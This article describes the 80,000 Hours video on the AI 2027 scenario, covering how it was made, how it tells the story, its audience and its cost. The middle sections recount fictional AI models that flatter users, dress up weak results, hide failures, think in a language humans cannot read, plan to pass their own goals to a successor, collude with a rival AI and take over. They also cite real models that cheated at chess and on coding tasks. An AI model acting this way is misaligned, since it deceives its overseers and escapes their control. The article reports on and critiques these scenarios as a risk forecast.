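# "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence": the 80,000 Hours video on AI 2027

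## Where the video came from and how it was made

"We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" is a YouTube documentary about 35 minutes long. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers addressing large global problems, published it in July 2025 as the first long film on its new channel, AI in Context. The presenter, Aric Floyd, retells AI 2027, a scenario in which AI outgrows human control within a few years. The makers expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but 80,000 Hours announced in early 2026 that the film had passed ten million.

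In the film, whose audio 80,000 Hours later replayed on its podcast, Floyd defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, which people could hire and instruct like a human worker. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described superintelligence in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) as AI "much better than the best humans at every cognitive task". An AI is aligned if it is really trying to do what its developers ask, and misaligned if it pursues other goals. In milder cases of misalignment, training may accidentally give a system the wrong goal without making it hostile to anyone. An adversarially misaligned system knows that its goals conflict with those of its developers and deceives them to get its way.

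### AI 2027 and its authors

AI 2027 came out in April 2025 as a website. It is a chronicle with dated entries that start in mid-2025 and cover single months in 2027, before the story splits into two endings. Charts and numerical forecasts run down the side of the page, and research supplements explain the reasoning. Its authors formed the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

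The method predates the organisation. In *What 2026 looks like*, written more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to write the most realistic history of the next few years that he could. He described 2022, then described 2023 as if his account of 2022 had come true, and continued this way to 2026, where he stopped and promised to carry the story further.

The essay's predictions were accurate enough to make him well known. In the introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, he and his colleagues list what he foresaw: chain-of-thought reasoning (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), heavier use of computing power at that stage, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later rewrote AI 2027 for style, noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the export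 controls came in 2022, not in 2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and that the predicted rise in AI propaganda never happened. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo conceded the error about propaganda and agreed that he had expected new chip factories too soon. Neither man is a neutral judge, but Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Asterisk and had found parts of AI 2027 too much like science fiction, also called the 2021 predictions "frighteningly accurate". It is less clear how far this record supports the sequel, since Kokotajlo and his co-authors warn that their forecast is much less certain after the end of 2026 than before it.

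OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay, and according to Alexander, the job limited what he could say in public. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that he worked on the company's governance team, where he wrote detailed internal reports on how a race to AGI might unfold, and that he left in 2024 over concerns that OpenAI was acting recklessly. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, which meant giving up millions of dollars in equity.

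Lifland wrote most of the scenario's first draft in early 2024. He holds first place on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, the American think tank. Thomas Larsen, founder of an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, joined around the middle of the year, and Romeo Dean, a master's student at Harvard, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are simulations of the arrival of AGI, and on comments from more than 100 people. Alexander then rewrote several drafts as a volunteer. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, his colleagues credit him with "the fun parts", and Lifland thinks Alexander probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

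Kokotajlo considered 2027, the year in the title, the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own development. By publication, his median, the date by which he thought the event as likely as not, had slipped to 2028, and other members of the team had later medians still. They kept 2027 partly because, as Alexander admitted, changing it would have been annoying. Lifland also grants that many of the details are individually unlikely, as they must be in any story this specific. But the team gained a text that people would read to the end, because in his experience a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument.

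Within a few weeks, by the AI Futures Project's count, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website, and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo went on the New York Times show Hard Fork and on Glenn Beck's programme, and members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland says the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

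The US vice-president, JD Vance, appears to have read AI 2027. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had earlier interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." There is little doubt which paper he meant, but because he gave no title, reports have treated the remark with varying caution. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says he "appeared to reference" AI 2027, while Axios' *First look* (2026) states as fact that he read it. The 80,000 Hours launch newsletter, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, says he "claims to have read" it. How closely he read it is not publicly known. The video includes a clip of the remark in its opening minutes.

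### 80,000 Hours turns towards AGI

80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. For more than a decade, 80,000 Hours had published articles, newsletters and long podcasts on problems including pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming, and it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In March 2025 it announced on the movement's online forum that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. In April it published a version for the general public on its website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*.

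Timing was the main reason. The organisation thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and it saw a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms were settled. It also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else. Old articles would stay up, but new ones on other subjects would have to meet a much higher standard, and staff would ask how much any piece of work helped AI go better. 80,000 Hours described this as "taking a bet" and accepted that it would neglect other causes to some extent.

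Some of the unhappiness came from people who liked the new direction. One supporter, whom the staff addressed as Rocky, found it valuable, even exciting, but wanted it in a spin-out or sister organisation under another name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a careers service for many causes, along with its search rankings and people's trust, and Rocky did not believe that smaller projects could fill the gap in the short term. Rocky also thought the forecast was no reason to narrow the focus. If transformative AI is five years away, the world needs its specialists in nuclear risk and biosecurity to do their best work now, including those who do not believe the forecast, and the old 80,000 Hours was good at helping people who had not adopted one particular worldview.

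A member of staff replied that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still build one, but it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site. The current site did not convey the urgency they felt. Work on nuclear and biological risks would continue where it was relevant to the arrival of AGI. The staff member conceded that a narrower focus might lose the traditional audience, which could even reduce the organisation's influence on AI, but pointed to the audiences that 80,000 Hours had never reached.

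Some time after January 2026, the organisation loosened the forecast behind the decision, changing "by 2030" on its website to "within the next decade". It added a note that it now considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date and gives neither period more than a 50% chance. This somewhat weakens the argument from urgency and slightly strengthens Rocky's. It doesn't affect the judgement that AI is the top problem, which the organisation had reached nine years before the shift.

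### From explainers to a channel

The April plan listed a "podcast and video programme" as one way to reach people. By then 80,000 Hours had made two explainer videos of about ten minutes each, on AI and on catastrophic pandemics, which summarised articles from its website. Phoebe Brooks, a writer and director, came up with the concepts, drafted the scripts, revised them with staff and outside experts, and hired the contractors who produced the films. Rodriguez narrated them. For the AI explainer, Brooks and her team filmed a tiny city of circuit boards through macro lenses to make it look big.

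Video appealed to 80,000 Hours partly because of its cost. The organisation estimated that an extra hour of attention from new audiences cost about a hundredth as much with a video as with an article, or about a tenth if the cost of making the video was included. Much of that attention came through advertisements. A forum member noted that the AI explainer had 1.1 million views but only 500 likes and 50 comments, and said such figures make viewers suspicious. The reply was that people were watching: the average viewer saw 58.7% of the video, and a quarter of viewers saw all of it. At that point, the organisation had not decided whether to make videos regularly or what kind to make.

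The podcast team, meanwhile, began to film its interviews. The video programme behind AI in Context is separate from the podcast and from the explainers. Chana Messinger heads it, and on 15 April 2025, less than two weeks after AI 2027 appeared, she was advertising for an editor of short videos for what she called the new programme. *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days*, a list of AI safety video projects, gives its staff as two full-time people, Messinger and Floyd, plus contractors.

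In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Messinger and Floyd write that they wanted the first long film to convey that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon, might determine much of how the coming decades play out, and is not on track to go well. A viewer could reject AI 2027's entire timeline and still accept all four points. Their intended audience was thoughtful people who had followed AI a little and were not yet sure what to make of it.

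Messinger and Floyd chose to tell a story because the channel was new and had not yet earned its viewers' trust. They suspected that a film called something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" (a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects) would depend more on existing trust, whereas strangers might sit through a good story from people they had never heard of. AI 2027 was such a story, and they thought it was unusually good at reaching people outside effective altruism. It also had credentials that the newsletter could cite, including Kokotajlo's record, Lifland's ranking and the dozens of war games.

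AI 2027 gave the team a story that somebody else had already written. In 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, a post about the channel's second film, Messinger listed as an open question whether the team could write its own stories without depending on experts and "the literal Scott Alexander". The choice also had a drawback. Matt Reardon later criticised the film for not making an argument, and the team itself came to feel that its first two productions had not addressed the central message directly.

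### Nine weeks in production

In a retrospective for 80,000 Hours posted on Christmas Eve 2025, Messinger wrote that the film took about nine weeks to make. It launched in July, so work began around May, a month or two after AI 2027 came out. Choosing the subject took almost no time. The outline and script took three to four weeks, the shoot took three days, and the launch came four and a half weeks after that. Messinger wrote that on the channel's first two films, the team kept working on the script "until and through the last minute", which added stress and required reshoots and extra voice-over.

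Much of the rest of her account describes how the team usually works. The team had made only two films at that point, so the description is a fair guide to how this one was made, though not a record of it. The team sends drafts of the script to colleagues at 80,000 Hours, outside volunteers and technical advisers. It rents a studio, hires a director of photography, a gaffer (the head of lighting), a sound operator and assistants, and shoots on professional cinema cameras. Interviews happen separately, often by video call. The first film was very probably made this way in London, since Messinger said the second cost more largely because crews and studios charge more in the San Francisco Bay Area than in London.

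The team then edits in rounds. A typical round might bring 200 or more comments, ranging from "this cut feels fast" to whether to reshoot a section. The editors keep separate versions for internal feedback, graphics work and outside reviewers. If the cut lacks a technical point, a hook or an ending with some emotional weight, the team records new narration or on-camera footage. Technical advisers sign off, and the team prepares a newsletter, a landing page and shorter cuts for other platforms. It prefers to launch midweek, which leaves working days to change the title and thumbnail. Messinger regards the writing as the bottleneck that keeps the channel from making more films.

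Floyd is a former actor, but Messinger values his understanding of the subject and his own views on it just as much. Brooks, who made the earlier explainers, has a background in film. Messinger calls her the project manager, producer and editor in the retrospective, and elsewhere also the director, so much of what appears on screen must be her work. Messinger ran the programme and wrote the launch post with Floyd. Messinger also thanks Daniel Recinto, Sam Watkins and Bella Forristal, among others, for their work on the programme.

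The team hadn't planned for the video to look like cinema. They had expected something closer to the explainers of Vox, the American news site, which typically run brisk narration over graphics. Messinger calls the outcome "kind of a lucky accident". That may be too modest, since she was working with both an actor and a director, and the director had already gone to the trouble of using a miniature city in a ten-minute summary of a web page. By the time the channel released its third long film, Brooks was working for 80,000 Hours full time.

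## What the video says and how it tells the story

Floyd begins with the opening claim of AI 2027, that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. He then turns to Kokotajlo, the man behind the claim, and calls him "very early and very right" about AI. He lists the 2021 predictions that Kokotajlo got right but leaves out the ones he got wrong. After the clip of Vance, still within the first 75 seconds, Floyd reveals that the scenario ends in human extinction unless people make different choices.

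Floyd spends the next two and a half minutes describing AI as it was in the summer of 2025, before the plot starts. He uses advertisements for an AI toothbrush and a robot cook to illustrate what he calls tool AI, narrow products that help people with a task, as calculators and Google Maps did before them. AGI, by contrast, would itself be a worker. He names three serious contenders in the English-speaking world, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and explains that cost keeps the field small. Training a leading model takes about a tenth of the world's supply of the most advanced chips. The method has barely changed since 2017, with developers putting more data and computing power ("compute") into the same basic design, the transformer.

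Floyd shows the growth in compute with blocks, using far fewer for GPT-3 in 2020 than for GPT-4 in 2023. The AI Futures Project puts the two training runs at 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, an increase of nearly 70 times. When the story reaches a fictional model with a hundred times the compute of GPT-4, Floyd says the team doesn't have enough blocks. The hundredfold figure is too high, since AI 2027 gives that model 10²⁷ operations, or fifty times GPT-4's total.

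### OpenBrain and its agents

The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional composite of the leading AI developers. In 2025 these companies release agents, AI systems that can carry out online tasks such as booking a holiday. Floyd compares them to enthusiastic interns who are sometimes shockingly incompetent. He then steps out of the fiction to say that this prediction has already come true, because OpenAI and Anthropic released their first agents in May. The aside makes the story look like a forecast that is on schedule, but the claim is loose, since the written scenario, published in April, already mentions Operator, an earlier agent from OpenAI.

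OpenBrain designs its next model, Agent-1, mainly to speed up AI research, and by 2026 research is moving 50% faster. In the written scenario, this means a week of work with the AI produces as much progress on algorithms as a week and a half without it. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from additional compute, which keeps growing at its usual pace.

Here Floyd pauses for the first of four sidebars, on feedback loops. Messinger (2025) writes in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that the team would rather find a story and attach technical points to it than make a pure explainer. Most of those points go in the sidebars. Floyd says people are used to things that grow at a steady rate, like trees or his pile of unread New Yorkers. He asks viewers to recall March 2020, when infections doubled about every three days. (At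 that rate a number grows about a thousandfold in a month.) AI could behave similarly once it helps to build its own successors, because each generation would shorten the wait for the next.

Floyd also says that OpenBrain keeps the full Agent-1 to itself. He reminds viewers that they have "a God's eye view" and that an ordinary member of the public would know little of this. The filmmakers made this secrecy begin about a year earlier than it does in the written scenario, where OpenBrain releases Agent-1 once its competitors have caught up with its previous model, and the first system it withholds is Agent-2. The change lets Floyd contrast what viewers know with what the public knows from the start, and he returns to this contrast at the climax.

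The film's account of 2026 is also more alarming than AI 2027's. In the film, China begins to nationalise its AI research, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the files of numbers that anyone could use to recreate a model. A cheaper version of Agent-1 goes on sale, and companies use it to replace people in any job done on a computer. "So a lot of them, probably yours," Floyd adds. The stock market soars, and major protests break out across the United States. In AI 2027, AI takes some jobs and creates others, the worst turmoil is among junior software engineers, and the protest is a single gathering of 10,000 people in Washington.

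Agent-2, which OpenBrain is training in January 2027, never stops learning. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 had access to the internet, it might be able to break into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. In February Chinese operatives steal its weights with the help of spies on OpenBrain's staff. The US government puts military personnel on the company's security team and orders a retaliatory cyberattack, which does little damage.

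In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode that replays the soundtrack, Rodriguez tells Kokotajlo that some people will find the theft "spy movie-y". Kokotajlo thinks it is quite plausible. Security staff at AI companies have told him privately that China has probably penetrated their firms already, though he says nobody has surveyed them. He says companies could separate their research teams or restrict access to the weights, but mostly don't, because that would slow them down relative to their rivals. In the written scenario, about 25 servers each leak around 4% of the weights, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

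Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and is better at coding than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human engineers working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. AI 2027 estimates that this makes progress on algorithms only four times as fast, because experiments still need scarce compute and adding programmers helps less and less. The video describes the workforce but not these limits, so a viewer could easily conclude that research now moves thousands of times faster.

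In July OpenBrain sells a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, which Floyd says is better than a typical OpenBrain employee at a tenth of the salary. (In the scenario's main text, it costs a tenth as much as the full Agent-3.) Companies lay off whole departments. White House officials worry about nuclear deterrence, propaganda and loss of control, and they know how much voters hate the technology, but they believe that stopping would mean losing to China. Agent-4 arrives two months later. A single copy is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at 50 times human speed, so a year of progress takes a week. OpenBrain's employees start to defer to Agent-4, much as an out-of-touch board defers to its chief executive.

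### How the AI comes to deceive its makers

After telling viewers that Agent-3 and Agent-4 are misaligned, Floyd pauses the story for two and a half minutes to explain how that happened. An interviewee says that developers do not specify exactly what an AI should do. They start with something like an empty brain and train its behaviour, somewhat like training an animal. This can go wrong because the AI may learn something other than what the developers wanted, or it may behave well only because it is being tested, like a job applicant who claims to be excited about the company but wants the job for the pay.

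Floyd then goes through the models in order. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, and he compares it to Leslie Knope, the earnest official in the sitcom *Parks and Recreation* who truly shares her department's goals. But it sometimes tells people what they want to hear, because it has learned that honest answers don't always please them.

Agent-3 flatters people too, but it also has the wrong goals. It has nothing against humans. Floyd blames the intensity of its training and compares the model to a company that maximises profit without being told to obey the law. According to AI 2027, OpenBrain first succeeds in training the model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, then trains it to complete long, difficult tasks. Honesty improves its score only where the graders can check it, so the model's idea of honesty loosens until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Habits that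 began as means to an end, such as gathering resources or impressing people, become goals in themselves. Agent-3 uses statistical tricks to make weak results look strong, and it hides its failures. The safety team sees fewer lies as training goes on but can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-4 is clever enough to be adversarially misaligned. More of the same training has given it drives to succeed at tasks, advance AI and accumulate knowledge and resources, and it treats human safety as an annoying constraint. Floyd says it "wants" things in the sense that Volkswagen wants less regulation, and he doesn't mean that Agent-4 is conscious. When OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to build its successor, it plans to pass its own goals on to Agent-5 instead of the company's.

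Floyd calls misalignment one of the most grounded parts of the story. He cites real AI systems that hacked a computer to win at chess, and others that cheated on coding tasks and learned to hide it when researchers called them out. These cases support the Agent-3 stage well but are weaker evidence for Agent-4, which has lasting aims of its own and works against its developers to achieve them. AI 2027 presents its account of the models' goals as one specific hypothesis and notes that researchers have reached no consensus. Floyd, as an all-knowing narrator, tells viewers that Agent-3 is not aligned, which nobody at OpenBrain is in a position to know.

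The deception also depends on a change in how the models think. People can read the chains of thought that current models write. Floyd suggests that a model could be more efficient if it thought in an "alien language" too dense for humans to follow, and in the story Agent-3 does. AI 2027 calls this neuralese. A word or part of a word carries about 17 bits of information, whereas a model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, so passing that state along directly could convey more than a thousand times as much. When AI 2027 was published, its authors knew of no leading company that had done this in its best models. AI 2027 also says that if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Floyd tells viewers that the switch will matter, but not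 that it is a guess or that so much of the plot depends on it.

### The vote and the two endings

OpenBrain's alignment team finds evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team's memo leaks to the New York Times, and the public, which had last heard about Agent-3-mini, learns that Agent-4 exists. A committee of ten executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The safety team wants to stop, which would undo months of progress. The executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is two months behind.

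Floyd now asks viewers to pause and decide how they would vote. They can push ahead, perhaps earning trillions of dollars and keeping America's lead, or slow down and risk losing it to China. The committee in the written scenario considers more options. The chief executive proposes a compromise, with more safety training and closer monitoring at almost full speed, and people also raise the possibility of a last-minute treaty or an attack on the Chinese project. Leaving these options out makes the viewer's choice simpler than the committee's. It also makes it easier for viewers to feel superior to the people who voted for the race, who don't appear to have had a respectable middle course.

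The video's race ending lasts four minutes and its slowdown ending less than two and a half, according to the YouTube chapter marks reproduced in Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. AI 2027's race ending was written first, by asking at each step what was most likely to happen next.

In that ending the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for the two of them. Agent-5 surpasses the best human experts in essentially every field, including corporate politics, and wins over the committee with product prototypes, cures for diseases and plans for beating China. It spreads through the government and the military until its users can't do without it. In 2028 it reaches a secret understanding with China's AI, which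 is also misaligned. The two systems stoke the arms race, because frightened governments hand over more control, and then engineer a peace treaty. Both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, and humans permanently lose control.

"There's no sudden apocalypse, though," Floyd says. Consensus-1 builds factories and gathers resources, and humanity eventually goes extinct because it is in the way, just as chimpanzees were killed off because they were in the way when people built Kinshasa. The indifference affects him most. AI 2027 describes a much more violent ending. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. The motive is the same in both versions. The filmmakers avoided the scenario's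 most lurid page by leaving out the weapons, but they also removed its explanation of how an AI could kill everyone.

The slowdown ending also begins with a six-to-four vote. OpenBrain isolates the copies of Agent-4, brings in dozens of outside researchers, finds firmer evidence of sabotage and shuts the system down. It restarts older models and builds Safer-1, which thinks only in English so that people can follow its reasoning. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to consolidate the country's AI projects, leaving OpenBrain with half of the world's AI compute. By 2028 it has Safer-4, which is far smarter than any human and aligned. Safer-4 negotiates peace with China's misaligned AI while the US government follows the talks. Fusion power, cures for many diseases and a universal basic income arrive over the next two years.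 An interviewee describes this ending as humanity muddling through and getting "only somewhat lucky", since the ten members of the committee still control Safer-4.

Floyd passes quickly over the hardest step, from a misaligned AI to an aligned one, which the AI Futures Project describes in some detail. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, researchers question isolated copies one by one, and the copies' lies contradict each other. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can read its thoughts. The team trains a series of flawed models, compares what each one thinks with what the team intended, and revises the training until it produces Safer-2, the first with the right goals. Whether this would work is an open question, but critics can at least examine the procedure. The film also leaves out how peace is reached. In the AI Futures Project summary, the United States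 gives the Chinese AI resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

### Floyd steps outside the story

After the second ending, Floyd says he thinks it very unlikely that events will unfold exactly as AI 2027 describes. But he takes seriously the forces behind the plot: increasingly powerful technology, an escalating race, and a conflict between caution and the desire to get ahead. He already sees the beginnings of all of them. He says the scenario is "not prophecy", but that anyone who treats it as pure fiction is missing the point.

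The presenter doesn't want to accept the scenario uncritically either, so he plays several objections from experts. One says that the slowdown ending makes alignment far too easy and looks "like a fantasy story". Another objection is that the public would accept neither ending, so both would require a complete collapse of democratic influence. A third is that people have wrongly promised AGI for 12 or 15 years, and that it will take at least another decade, probably much more. A milder critic expects AI to take longer than AI 2027 predicts to get from automating research engineers to being radically superhuman, and guesses 2031.

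Floyd says that none of the experts doubts a wild future is coming, and that they differ only over whether today's kindergartners will finish college before it arrives. He then reads out a statement by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who writes that time travel and Martians are science fiction, whereas even many sceptical experts think people may build superintelligence in the next decade or two. Floyd's summary fits the objections about timing, but not the first two, which concern whether alignment would work and whether voters would tolerate any of this. He also doesn't mention that Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028, which viewers could learn only from a link in the description.

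Floyd draws three conclusions. The first is that AGI could arrive soon, because no great discovery seems to stand in the way. The second is that the world will not be ready by default, because companies have incentives to build machines that nobody can understand or switch off. The third is that AGI is about geopolitics, power and "your job" as well as technology. Between the first and second, he warns that even the good ending leaves most of the planet's resources to fewer than a dozen people, and that the public can demand transparency now but may lose the leverage to do so. The AI Futures Project's own list of eight takeaways has none about jobs, but it includes the finding that no American AI project is on track to protect its models from theft by a foreign state by 2027.

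An interviewee, almost certainly Kokotajlo, the only one 80,000 Hours named when it announced the film, then says what governments should do. He would bar companies from building superintelligence until they know how to make it safe and keep it under democratic control. The race to build it makes this difficult, because a law in one state, or even one country, does not bind the others. Until powerful AI is imminent, he mostly advocates transparency, which would build public awareness and the capacity to act later.

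Floyd's closing appeal is broader and much less specific. He says reading AI 2027 made him want to call his family, after years of discussing the risks mainly with friends and colleagues. He tells viewers that besides enthusiasm and dismissal, they have the option to "stress out about it a lot and maybe do something about it". He describes the people already working on the problem as scared but determined, and says there are far too few of them. He asks anyone who can see how they might fit in to get in touch, and everyone else to talk about it with friends and family. He ends by asking viewers what they found least plausible and suggesting that they send the film to a sceptical friend, an uncle who is curious about ChatGPT or their member of Congress. 80,000 Hours put the practical steps in the video's description, which linked to its job board, a two-hour course on the future of AI, and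 a tool for writing to US or UK representatives in 60 seconds.

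## How many people it reached, what it cost and what followed

80,000 Hours launched its AI in Context channel on 9 July 2025. On the third day the film had 178,000 views, more than three times the most its makers had expected. 80,000 Hours counted nearly two million by the end of the first week. The film had passed two million by 24 July, when the channel had 85,000 subscribers, and three million within a month. It had 5.1 million views in September, 8.9 million in December and just over ten million in early 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), a job advertisement from May, gives the latest official figure, which is still "10M+". Well over half of the December total came after the first month, but daily views had fallen a long way by then, and the May figure suggests that they stayed low.

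These figures are for views, so anyone who comes back is counted again. By December viewers had played 1.4 million hours of the film, or nine to ten minutes per view. That is 29% of the running time, and probably too short to reach the committee's vote. When Messinger asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how good this was, it said 40% to 50% would be solid for a long video. She thought that benchmark was too high. A reader added that long films always lose more of their audience and that ten minutes is an impressive average. Messinger also gave 23.3% for the earlier AI explainer, which 80,000 Hours had once put at 58.7%, so these percentages evidently depend on when and how they are measured.

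The video's audience was very large for 80,000 Hours. In 2024 people spent about 579,000 hours with all of the organisation's content, including 157,000 on its website. The video more than doubled the yearly total in under six months. It also brought in about 197,000 subscribers, or one for every 45 views.

### How it spread

80,000 Hours found the film an early audience by promoting it in a newsletter to 500,000 people. Only 4% of the traffic came from outside YouTube, so the site's recommendations, searches and subscriptions must account for nearly all the rest. The click-through rate (the share of people who click on a video when YouTube offers it to them) rose over time. Messinger took this to mean that the strangers YouTube found liked the film even more than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. That may be right, but people decide to click before they have seen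 the film, based on its title and thumbnail, and the team kept changing both.

The team makes dozens of thumbnails for each film, most of them after launch. YouTube lets a channel show different versions to different viewers and compare the results. The team starts with a few favourites and runs each test for about six hours, because the numbers often shift between the third hour and the sixth. During the first few days, somebody checks the results almost continuously. If one version does well, the designers make more like it, and if nothing stands out, they try something quite different. They usually change titles separately so they can tell which change made the difference. They once tested thumbnails through paid advertisements before a launch, but the results were poor predictors of performance afterwards. Large text works, and so do graphs, which surprised the team, while Floyd's face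 helps only sometimes. Messinger believes that at least two of the winning thumbnails for the first three films did not exist on launch day, and she calls this testing crucial to the success of the AI 2027 film.

People also shared the film in group chats and on social media. If the share of views from outside YouTube stayed at 4%, it came to about 350,000 views by December. Recommendations from famous people may matter less than one would think. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, told his followers to watch the channel's second film twice, but Messinger found no obvious increase in its views.

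### Topic or craft

Messinger lists more than a dozen reasons for the film's success, including its subject, its story format, Brooks's cinematic images, a strong opening, Floyd's charm, the serious researchers he cites and an ending with some emotional weight. Other people's videos about AI 2027 support the idea that the subject helped. One by the BBC World Service did exceptionally well for the BBC, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her average. Yoganathan's result is stronger evidence because her skills and regular audience presumably hadn't changed much since her previous video.

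The best evidence that the video succeeded through craft, and not just a lucky choice of subject, is that the team's later films also drew large audiences. *If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One* came out on 2 October 2025. It is about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, which had begun to post Nazi abuse and call itself "MechaHitler". By December the film had 2.7 million views, and the average view covered 35% of it, more than for the AI 2027 video. A third film, on another subject, has also passed a million views.

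But the later films benefited from the earlier success. The channel had well over 100,000 subscribers when the Grok film appeared, and a scandal involving Musk attracts attention however it is filmed. AI videos were also popular at the time. A single video on Drew Spartz's channel, AI Species, got eight million views in three weeks.

Separating the effect of the subject from that of the craft would require the same team to film a dull subject with equal care, or many teams of varying skill to film AI 2027. In the existing comparisons, the presenter, the audience, the date and often the subject all differ. The comparisons also leave out failures, since nobody has counted the AI 2027 videos that few people watched. Michaël Trazzi, who makes films and short clips about AI safety, thinks that a video 10% better than its rivals gets far more than 10% more promotion from YouTube. If so, a good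 subject and good craft multiply each other's effect, and the ten million views can't sensibly be divided between them.

### What an hour of attention cost

The film took about $50,000 in direct spending and roughly 450 hours of staff time. Messinger puts the total cost at about $160,000. People watched it for 1.4 million hours, so each hour of viewing cost about $0.11. The Grok film cost slightly more, about $174,000, partly because of its props and travel. People watched it for 419,000 hours, so each hour of viewing cost around $0.40.

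Staff time is the least certain part of the cost. Messinger's total implies a value of more than $240 for each hour of work. Floyd gave outside evaluators a lower figure of $75,200 for all the staff time, which reduces the total to $126,000 and the cost of an hour of viewing to $0.09. But 450 hours looks low for a nine-week production, since two full-time people would normally work about 720 hours in that time, though Messinger and Floyd also had other things to do. These uncertainties don't change the result much, since an hour of viewing would still cost only $0.19 if the staff cost were twice what Messinger assumed.

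The value of each watch hour matters much more. Messinger compares it with an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. YouTube viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the organisation wants to reach, and they are probably less engaged, but most would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She thinks a watch hour could reasonably be worth anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of a reading hour. At 1/3, matching one reading hour takes three watch hours and costs about $0.34. At 1/300, it takes 300 watch hours and costs about $34.

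Messinger says that even the higher price is towards the cheap end for programmes 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. A rough check makes this look less certain. The organisation spent $10.38 million in 2024, or about $18 per hour people spent with its content, and that money also paid for career advice and a job board. The film is better value than this average only if an hour spent watching it is worth more than about 1/160 of an ordinary hour with the organisation's content, and Messinger's range of estimates for that fraction extends well below 1/160.

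Between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on paid marketing, mainly social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTubers. The campaigns generally met their targets, but when the organisation analysed their impact in the second quarter of 2025, it found that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It cut that spending and decided to put more into content that people find for themselves, starting with video.

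### A formula for quality

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to measure the quality of attention as well as the quantity. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform whose popular projects include AI safety videos, and Abramovitch helps to choose its grants. In September 2025 Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed this unit:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

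Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or relevant talent counts for more. Most audiences should fall between 1 and 10, though Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion. Qf is fidelity, or how well the video conveys an important message. Evaluators compare it with the average video by Robert Miles, a veteran AI safety YouTuber. If they would trade two minutes of the video for one minute of Miles, they enter 0.5, the score Abramovitch gave AI in Context. Qm is how much the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. If a video scores 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for agreement, each minute of viewing counts as 1.5 (4 × 0.5 × 0.75).

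By this measure, good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about ten unadjusted minutes per dollar. AI in Context scored well even though it had spent over $100,000 on one film, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 for others. Chen wrote that he might have expected many cheap videos to beat a few expensive ones.

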